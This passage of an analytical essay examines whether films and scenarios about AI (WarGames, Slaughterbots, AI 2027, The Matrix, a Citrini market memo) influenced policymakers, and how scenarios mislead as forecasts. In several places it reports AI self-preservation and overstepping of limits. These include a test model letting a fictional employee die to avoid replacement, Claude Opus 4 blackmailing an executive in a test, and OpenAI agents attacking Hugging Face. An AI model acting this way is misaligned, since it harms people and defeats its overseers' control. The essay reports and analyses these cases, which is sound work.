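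In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting government computers. The film probably prompted Reagan's question, and no one can show even that much influence for a work about superintelligence. It is less clear whether the directive depended on the film. Fifteen months passed between the question and the signature, and NSA officials had other reasons to want the new powers. The computer scientist Willis Ware had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could break into shared military computers. Kaplan also published his account more than 30 years after the meeting and relied heavily on interviews.

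Ware had advised the writers of *WarGames*, so in a sense his warning reached the president through Hollywood after 16 years. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for campaigners. But Reagan could ask Vessey, whose staff could find out within a week whether people could break into military computers. A president who asked a similar question about a superintelligence would get conflicting opinions.

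The evidence from Congress is better because it was recorded at the time. Representative Dan Glickman opened a hearing on computer security in September 1983 by showing about four minutes of *WarGames*. One witness was Neal Patrick, a teenager from Milwaukee whose group had broken into real computers, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A House committee report on the 1984 computer-crime legislation then described the film as "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities" of a personal computer. Legislators used the film in their argument, but they had also heard from a real teenager who had done much the same thing, so they might well have passed the law without the film.

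### Biden and Mission: Impossible

In 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity. On 30 October that year, he signed an executive order that required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" after it.

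Reed's remark is good evidence that Biden saw the film, but it implies that Biden was already worried. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned that a few seconds of recording are enough to clone a voice. The film probably did not lead to the order, because it opened in American cinemas on 12 July and nine days later the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

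### Campaigners who avoided science fiction

Opponents of autonomous weapons have the most experience of arguing with governments about machines that resemble those in films. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist whose survey experiment with Kevin Young found no effect from the phrase "killer robots", also studied how the campaigners used science fiction. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) draws on in-depth interviews with leading advocates and her observation of campaign events. She had summarised some of her findings in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

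Carpenter found that science fiction at first made campaigners less willing to act. Scientists began to raise the alarm about autonomous weapons around 2007, but the established disarmament groups they asked for help turned them down, fearing that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse the groups of spreading Hollywood-style fears. The groups didn't launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until April 2013. This is stronger evidence that fiction changed a decision than there is for any of the presidents, although campaigners rather than lawmakers made the decision, and fiction discouraged them from acting.

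Journalists had been illustrating stories about military robots with Terminators since at least 2007, so the campaign could not avoid the comparison. Its members adopted the name "killer robots" partly to deal with it. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter it was best to mention science fiction at the start, then drop it and turn to the real world. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In reports and meetings with governments, the campaigners instead used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control".

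Carpenter attended the first United Nations meeting of experts on these weapons in Geneva in May 2014, where delegates from 87 countries spoke. According to Good Authority, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction wanted to portray the campaigners' case as hype. One expert began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Someone who presents a fictional superintelligence to officials should expect opponents to use it to portray the risk as hype.

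### Slaughterbots

Three years later, the campaign did show delegates *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film of about eight minutes that the Future of Life Institute made with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It opens with a product launch, where a chief executive shows his audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the head of a dummy. News broadcasts then report that swarms of these drones have killed politicians and student activists, and that nobody knows who sent them. Russell explains at the end that the technologies in the film already exist and only need to be combined and made smaller.

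The drone in *Slaughterbots* is a diegetic prototype, but the filmmakers wanted audiences to support a ban on it rather than want to buy it. They also avoided the Terminator comparison by having the drones attack whomever their owner chooses instead of rebelling. The film therefore depicts misuse, not loss of control.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots screened the short film *Slaughterbots* at a side event in Geneva in November 2017, during the first formal meeting of a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, so some delegates saw it. But the film did not cause the talks, because governments had agreed in December 2016 to set up the group.

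Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected to the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*, published in IEEE Spectrum that December. He accepted that somebody could build such a drone, but he found four assumptions the plot depends on questionable at best: that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep the weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks on such a scale. Even a net, for example, can stop a very small drone.

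Russell replied in the same magazine a month later, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They argued that a treaty would have to stop arms companies from making drones in huge numbers, but not every amateur from building one, because an attack like the one in the film depends on mass production. Their answer works only if governments would otherwise buy the weapons, which was the first assumption Scharre had questioned.

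Events since then have partly supported both sides. Russia and Ukraine have built small explosive drones by the million, so Scharre's critics were right that states would mass-produce cheap flying weapons. But human pilots still steer most of them, and both armies have hung nets over roads and vehicles to protect them. Neither army has used the drones to kill thousands of selected civilians at once, as happens in the film.

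The treaty has made much less progress. The expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles that are not legally binding. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on the weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, the year the group's current mandate ends. Almost nine years after the screening, there is still no treaty, and the states that oppose one have military reasons that a film can do little to change.

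### What Vance said about AI 2027

The evidence that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* comes from a podcast by the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about the scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), an episode dated 15 May. A few days later he interviewed Vance for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) and asked how much he worried about AI, mentioning that the podcast's previous guest had prophesied imminent doom.

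Vance replied that he was optimistic about jobs. He said that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work and that AI might let truck drivers get more sleep. He was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, a loss of cyber security that would leave nobody's bank account safe, and attacks on communications in space. He added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name *AI 2027*, but he almost certainly meant it.

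Vance says he read the scenario, but that does not show he used it to support a position. He did not mention misalignment or describe anything in the plot. Douthat brought up loss of control when he asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, and his question also referred to the arms race. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (the PRC is the People's Republic of China). He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

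Showing that *AI 2027* changed Vance's view would require an earlier statement from him on the same subject. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, as the Associated Press (2025) reported. But a person can oppose most regulation and still be unsure about pausing in an emergency, so the two statements don't show that his view changed. He was still wary of excessive regulation in September 2026, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

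### Caution or a race

Critics of *AI 2027* think Vance's answer shows that the scenario backfired by convincing him that China was the reason not to pause. They argue that the rivalry with China drives the plot and takes up much of the text, so a politician who reads it quickly will remember a thriller about a Chinese company that steals an American model and nearly catches up. In their view, politicians who are offered a choice between pausing and beating China will not choose to pause.

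Its defenders point out that officials in Washington had been competing with China over new technologies for more than a decade and didn't need a scenario to give them the idea. They argue that a vice president who already thought this way might have been expected to reject a pause outright, but Vance said he didn't know. Any serious plan for a pause has to answer his doubt about whether China would stop too.

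Part of Vance's answer supports the critics. He feared that Americans would become slaves to Chinese-controlled AI, which assumes that the Chinese government could control it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China cannot control its system either. Vance did not mention this, or that managers and officials in the story use the same argument when they refuse to slow down, and almost everyone is killed as a result.

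That still doesn't show that the scenario made him more eager to race. Vance was answering a question that already mentioned the arms race, in a few sentences at the end of an hour-long interview. He probably would have mentioned China even if he had never read *AI 2027*. His answer is therefore poor evidence for either reading. It suggests only that he was not thinking mainly about the part of the story about misalignment.

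The AI Futures Project says on its front page that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it hopes to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. Readers, especially those who govern, will look for recommendations anyway. The project's later proposal for 2040 does make recommendations, and Lawfare describes it as an attempt to prevent a race.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser in the White House, also knew the scenario. He complained about it after its authors revised their dates, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Mythos, a real model, seems to have had a more direct effect on the administration. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes a call in 2026 on which Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that models able to find software vulnerabilities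 on their own threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Officials drafted an executive order in response to such threats, but Trump decided at the last minute not to sign it, according to *Vance warns AI shouldn't outrank humans in war*. In Rome a year earlier, Vance had talked about bank accounts and cyber security, so he may have been ready to take Mythos seriously, but he gave no sign then that these worries came from *AI 2027*.

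### The Matrix in a House hearing

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses on AI. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity (official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

Krishnamoorthi's clip from *The Matrix* was one of many exhibits in his opening statement. He began with a poster of a paralysed woman who could speak again with the help of AI, then showed a therapy chatbot's reply to a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents. Next, he played a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. After the *Matrix* clip, he told the committee that it had just seen the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called the army a form of AGI and said this nightmare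 scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress.

Between those two remarks, though, Krishnamoorthi warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to watch and suppress Americans. This is a different danger from the one in the clip, since the machines in *The Matrix* serve no government and their prisoners would be no better off if another country had built them. He used the same clip to support both the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of a rival controlling it, much as Vance had combined the two in Rome a month before.

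He also said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe, a conclusion that fits the clip better. He said he was therefore working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to humans. He was clearly citing fiction in support of a bill, but this doesn't show that the film gave him the idea, since he was already working on the bill when he played the clip. That day, he and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a different bill, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. It followed the committee's investigation of DeepSeek.

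Later in the hearing, Krishnamoorthi turned to evidence from real systems. He asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about an experiment in which the company had a model play an AI called Alex and told it that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. Given the chance to let Kyle die, the model did so. Clark confirmed this and stressed that Anthropic had deliberately set up an extreme case. He had already told the committee that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail an executive in a similar test, and that models from every major AI company behaved similarly.

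These tests are partly fiction, because the company, the emails and Kyle are all invented. But the model, rather than anyone at Anthropic, wrote the line in which Alex lets Kyle die, whereas screenwriters wrote everything the machines do in *The Matrix*. Unlike a film clip, the test can therefore be evidence of how a real system behaves, at least in an artificial situation.

Judging by the extracts in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, other members mostly responded to the testimony and the experiments. Neal Dunn asked about the blackmail test and Nathaniel Moran about the automation of AI research. Jill Tokuda asked whether a government that lost control of its AI could create a new, independent actor that every country would have to deal with. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the members that the race to superintelligence was "humanity against time" and that they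 should set up a classified programme to test for the risk of losing control. Dusty Johnson told him that what the committee had heard that day had probably "scared the hell out of" many of its members.

Transformer noted in the same newsletter that Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Within a week of the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that measure. But opposition had begun before the hearing and included Republican senators and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, so neither *The Matrix* nor the hearing is likely to explain the vote.

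### Rogue agents and departing researchers

When members of Congress became much more alarmed in 2026, they mostly talked about real systems and people. In April, the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) covered a House roundtable where many attendees worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The report's science-fiction reference came from a delighted Eric Burlison of Missouri, who said that one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

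In September, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic warned in a widely shared message that the company and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) links the mood among legislators that week to warnings from Anthropic insiders. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a real attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the attack. Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal regulator and "kill switches", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Dozens of legislators were promoting proposals, but there was little sign that Congress would pass any of them before the midterm elections.

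The legislators named the researcher and the attack as their reasons, and both came just before the proposals. By then, *AI 2027* had been available for 17 months and *The Matrix* for 27 years. It is still plausible that the films and scenarios had prepared legislators to understand these events, and the records can't rule it out. An official who has read about Agent-4, for example, may grasp more quickly why a swarm of agents that ignores its instructions matters.

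Kokotajlo's appearances in 2026 are the best evidence that a scenario can help its author reach lawmakers. On 30 September he testified to Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He told the senators there was about a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He used the Hugging Face attack to help them imagine this, saying that its swarm had about 1,000 members and that companies that automated their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

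The senators may have known Kokotajlo from *AI 2027*, but they also had reason to invite him because he used to work at OpenAI and the subject was an attack by OpenAI's agents. Anadolu Agency's *Yapay zekanın risklerine karşı uzmanlardan uyarı* lists Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Chris Painter of METR among the other witnesses. Their organisations test AI systems and are not known for fiction. Kokotajlo also spoke at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, where he called for more transparency and slower development. dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) lists former Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers among the other witnesses there, and links the hearing to disclosures that rogue models had gone online and acted without permission.

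Legislators who want to ban superintelligence also prefer to quote scientists. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Senator Bernie Sanders cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%. Representative Yassamin Ansari asks how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies will have to warn Congress before it regulates those companies. Politicians who cite such warnings can point to people who know the technology and have something to lose by speaking. Playing a film clip invites the same reply that campaigners against autonomous weapons spent years trying to avoid.

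## When a scenario is read as a forecast

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo began to give later dates for AGI, and critics announced that the events of *AI 2027* had been postponed. Only a forecast can be postponed, but he and his colleagues had offered the scenario both as a forecast and as a story about one possible future. Any detailed scenario has the same problem, because the details that make it believable also make it less likely.

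### The conjunction rule and the conjunction fallacy

According to the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

This is because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. A scenario is a long conjunction, which is why a 20-step story has only about a 1% chance even if each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. With ten such steps, multiplying the probabilities gives

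0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

The same multiplication can make a real possibility look negligible if someone underestimates the probabilities of the steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given Trump higher chances at the later ones. Similarly, a company that has already automated coding is more likely to automate research than it seemed beforehand.

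People often break the conjunction rule without noticing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. When the description was left out, almost everybody obeyed the rule. The students apparently judged how well each statement matched Linda's description, and feminism matched it much better than banking did.

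Training in statistics made the mistake less common, at least when the two statements about Linda were easy to compare. Even then, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it. Expert knowledge of the subject did not help, as practising doctors made the same mistake 91% of the time when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms.

Scenario writers mostly add causes rather than character traits, but causes have a similar effect. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked students, and attendees at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Most of the attendees were professional analysts. Some participants saw only the event, while others saw it with a possible cause.

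| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate for event and cause together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

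One group of forecasters rated an invasion followed by a break in relations more than three times as likely as another group rated a break for any reason. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first estimate how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, then adjust too little for how unlikely the invasion is.

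Some psychologists have objected that participants may take "probable" to mean "believable", and fewer people make the mistake when asked how many people out of 100 fit each description. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because in a dice game with a $25 prize, where the question did not mention probability, 65% of players bet on a sequence that was necessarily less likely than another on offer. In any case, a reader who confuses "believable" with "probable" will also overestimate how likely a well-written scenario is.

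Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. People tend to think an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, is more probable than an equally likely outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A story in which an AI system takes over in ten steps may therefore seem more likely than it should, because the reader doesn't picture all the ways the takeover could fail. The same bias favors hopeful scenarios such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which two governments have to sign a treaty, verify it and keep to it for years.

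### Imagined events and fictional evidence

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some householders heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

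The effect reverses when an event is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A writer who asks readers to picture a mind far beyond their own may therefore make superintelligence seem less likely, while one who writes about chips, memos and committee votes may make it seem more likely, even though neither has given readers any evidence.

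Yudkowsky warned about a related mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who discuss AI by asking how to avoid the events of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* know that the films are invented, but they still treat them as past cases to learn from. Unlike the events a historian studies, these never happened, and a screenwriter chose them because they make a good film. Even people who try to reject the film's version start from it, and may never consider futures that no film has shown. Krishnamoorthi's use of *The Matrix* at a House hearing is open to this objection, because the clip gave the committee no evidence about real AI systems.

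The warning applies to careful scenarios too, including the story of Sable that Yudkowsky later published with Soares. A reader can learn from such a story how a takeover might work, but shouldn't count it as a real case.

### One story and a family of stories

Kokotajlo says that events will almost certainly not follow *AI 2027* exactly, but he expects them to resemble it broadly. This is the best reply to the multiplication argument, because a scenario can represent many paths to a similar outcome, and the chance that events follow one of them can be far higher than the chance of any particular path.

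Suppose an outcome needs four steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it. A writer turns them into a story and adds five details, such as which company leads and who wins an election, each with a 50% chance of being right.

The exact story: 0.7^4 × 0.5^5 ≈ 0.0075

All stories with the same four steps: 0.7^4 ≈ 0.24

The exact story has a less than 1% chance of happening, but the family of stories it belongs to has a 24% chance. Showing that the writer chose the wrong company or president doesn't change the 24%. The outcome may also be possible without all four steps, which would make it more likely still.

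Authors who rely on this reply have to say in advance which steps are essential, or they could dismiss every failed prediction as a detail. They then have to show that the outcome stays much the same when the details change. A different vice president would barely change the outcome of *AI 2027*. But *AI 2027* acknowledges that a bad ending would be much less likely if AI systems kept reasoning in readable English, so some way for the systems to hide their reasoning is close to essential.

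The writers also need evidence from outside the story for how probable the family of scenarios is, because spending months imagining a future may well make it seem more likely to them. Finally, they have to look as hard for paths that end well as for paths that end badly, because a long list of bad paths is weak evidence of the odds if nobody has tried to list the good ones.

### The reaction to AI 2027's later dates

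Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" soon after it appeared, and repeated the criticism when Kokotajlo revised his dates. Marcus had accepted that the future could conceivably go exactly as the scenario described, but thought it vastly more likely that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo agrees that the exact story is unlikely, but they disagree about similar scenarios, because Marcus thinks the future might look nothing like *AI 2027*.

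Marcus also read too much into the new dates. He was roughly right to say that Kokotajlo had come round to his view that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But he also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was", which Kokotajlo's revision doesn't support. A forecaster with a median of 2030 thinks there is an even chance that AGI will arrive by then, and part of that chance falls before the term ends in January 2029.

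Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's own and may be harsher than anything Krishnan said. The complaint is understandable if Krishnan took the title to be the date the team expected, but the team disclosed its later median dates in a note when the scenario came out.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to such complaints and says the team was never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. The year in that scenario's title was close to the one the team considered most likely (its mode), but earlier than its members' median forecasts.

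The mode and the median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, and the median is 2030. The forecaster also sees a 77% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with a new median, or with the output of a new model. Such comparisons exaggerate how much its forecasts changed, though the medians still moved considerably in nine months. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 at publication to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it has added a paragraph about its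 uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

Some coverage did include the necessary caveats. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But anyone who saw only the headline would think that one expert had predicted a date for the end of the world and then moved it back.

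The team's answer is accurate, but it doesn't excuse the title, which they kept even though Kokotajlo's median had already moved. Many more people will hear a scenario's name than read its notes, and a title with a single year in it sounds like a prediction for that year.

### A memo from June 2028

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario with a much clearer label, and journalists linked it to a fall in share prices the next day. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with the investor Alap Shah, is a fictional media artefact in the form of a memo to clients. At the top, the real date, 22 February 2026, is crossed out and replaced by 30 June 2028. The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

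In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Companies replace office workers with AI systems and spend the savings on more AI. The workers they dismiss spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut more jobs to protect their profits. People's AI assistants find the cheapest delivery service for every meal and avoid card fees, which hurts DoorDash and Mastercard. By 2028 even borrowers with excellent credit struggle to pay their mortgages.

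The memo describes economic disruption, not loss of control. Its AI systems do what people ask, without deceiving their owners or resisting correction, and the damage comes from companies' individually sensible decisions. The memo is still useful evidence about scenarios in general, because share prices give a quick, public measure of how an audience reacted.

The format makes the story seem real, and a preface can't easily undo that. Citrini Research put invented news items throughout the memo, attributing several to Bloomberg and giving real companies invented results. In one, growth at the software company ServiceNow has slowed and its shares have fallen 18%. A screenshot of this item would leave out the preface that labels the memo a scenario. The earliest items are dated October 2026, so readers can now start comparing them with real results.

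On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. DoorDash and American Express, both mentioned in the memo, each lost at least 6%, as Insider.gr's *Το τρίπτυχο που πυροδότησε scare trade* reported. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

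Other news could also have contributed to the fall. On the same day, Anthropic announced that its software could help to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that banks still use. IBM, which sells the computers that run many of these programs, fell 13.2%, its worst day since 2000. The writer Nassim Taleb also warned investors about bankruptcies among software companies. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* attributed the market's fall to both AI worries and the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs the previous Friday. It is hard to attribute IBM's fall to the memo, or DoorDash's to tariffs. A better test of the memo's effect would compare the companies it named with similar ones it left out.

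The firm's founder, James van Geelen, gave a similar account. Oninvest quotes him as telling Bloomberg that investors were already anxious about AI's side effects and that the memo brought this anxiety to a head. He also said he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had known that stocks would react.

It is tempting to conclude that traders ignored the label and took the scenario for a forecast, but prices can fall without anybody making that mistake. If a crash would cut the value of shares by 38%, an investor who thinks it has become 2.6 percentage points more likely should pay about 1% less for them:

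0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%

That is as much as the S&P 500 lost on the day. The traders may have overreacted, since the memo contained a story rather than new data. Or they may have noticed a risk they had neglected, which is what Citrini Research said it wanted. The price falls fit either explanation.

Critics responded to the memo as if it were a forecast. Fortune (2026) described it as "financial fiction" and reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal based on current economic data. Such data can show whether the first steps of the story have begun, but they can't rule out a crash in 2028. Citrini Research had itself ended the memo by reminding readers that it was still February 2026 and that the damaging feedback loops hadn't started.

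A probability beside the label would have given the two sides something more definite to argue about. Van Geelen may have supplied one later. A summary of the Odd Lots podcast interview *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026) gives his estimate as 10–15%, but it also misdates the memo, so the figure needs checking against the recording.

### What each remedy costs

Scenario writers have several ways to stop readers from mistaking a story for a forecast, but most of these methods make the story a little less powerful.

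| Remedy | Mistake it could prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "a scenario, not a prediction" | Taking the whole work for a forecast | Very little |
| A stated probability | Taking a possible future for the expected one | A low number gives readers an excuse to ignore the story |
| Several endings | Thinking that one outcome is inevitable | Much more writing, and less suspense |
| A dated list of revisions | Taking an old estimate for the current one | Each change can become an embarrassing headline |

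Labels are the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Green and Brock found that calling a story fact or fiction generally made no difference to what readers believed afterwards, and many of their readers couldn't remember the label. Citrini Research put a label at the start of its scenario and a reminder at the end, but people who see only an excerpt can miss both. A designer can at least print the word "fiction" on every image. This spoils the illusion slightly, but anyone who shares a single cover or invented headline will also share the label.

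Readers learn more from a probability, as long as the writer says what it is a probability of. If Kokotajlo had published only his chance for the exact events of *AI 2027*, readers would have seen a tiny number and might have stopped there. A figure for the whole family of similar scenarios, such as the chance of fully automated AI research by a given year, would be more useful and more alarming. Even 10% is a lot for an outcome that includes human extinction. Writers should make this estimate before writing the story, or ask people who haven't read it, since Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave higher numbers once they had a cause in mind. Stating the estimate as a number of futures out of 100 may also help readers.

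Writers who dislike numbers could instead use words with assigned probabilities. A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested "Words of Estimative Probability", a vocabulary that the CIA analyst Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports, in which "probable" means about 75%. This works only if readers know the scheme.

Multiple endings keep readers from mistaking a scenario for a forecast only if the story branches early enough. *AI 2027* has two endings, which show that disaster isn't inevitable, but they share everything up to the committee's vote in the autumn of 2027, so a reader who chooses either one has already accepted the dates. A third branch in which AI progress slowed in 2026 would have prevented more of the later confusion, but it would also have weakened the urgency that makes the scenario gripping.

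A list of revisions can go on a separate page, so it doesn't detract from the story. The AI Futures Project's list puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by December 2022, before it moved later again. The first two dates are rough because the project inferred them from forecasts he had made about 2040. Still, the list shows that he hasn't always put AGI a few years away, and that his estimates have moved earlier by much more than they have moved later.

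The project published this list only after newspapers reported a delay. If it had put current medians and the date of their last revision beside the scenario's title from the start, Krishnan and the headline writers would have been much less likely to miss them. The project stated plainly that its next scenario was a recommendation, not a prediction, but it again put a year in the title, *AI 2040*.

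## Objections: industry interest, distraction and effects on AI training

A story about superintelligence can do harm even if its writer labels it honestly, states its probability and keeps a list of revisions. Critics say such stories help AI companies sell their products, or draw attention away from people whom AI systems already hurt. A newer worry is that AI models are trained on these stories and then act like the machines in them.

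### Who gains from an all-powerful machine

James O'Sullivan, who teaches English and digital humanities at University College Cork, criticizes the industry in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published by Noema in December 2025. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it. He argues that executives make themselves look indispensable by warning of extinction, use the race against less careful rivals to justify almost unlimited spending, and keep the public out of decision-making by claiming special expertise. He says the usual forecast that AGI will arrive in five to 20 years also suits them, because it is soon enough to attract investment but far enough away to put off accountability.

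O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board tried to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's backers ignored the talk of saving humanity as soon as it threatened their money. The episode shows that investors and staff could overrule a board meant to restrain the company, but it provides little evidence about whether stories of superintelligence had attracted the investment. O'Sullivan thinks such stories explain why Microsoft invested $13 billion, but he also mentions that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in many of its products, which is an ordinary reason to invest.

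In *Orga is not Mecha*, Teresa Heffernan (2024) argues that people in the AI industry fear machines that act on their own because they take fiction literally. She considers this fear irrational, a psychological displacement that lets the industry avoid thinking about its responsibility for environmental and social damage. Her main example is the director Stanley Kubrick, who consulted computer scientists for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film that then influenced AI research. When he returned to the subject in the 1980s with *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, he had lost faith in the scientists' vision, and he planned a dark fairy tale about a corporation that believes it can turn machines into living beings.

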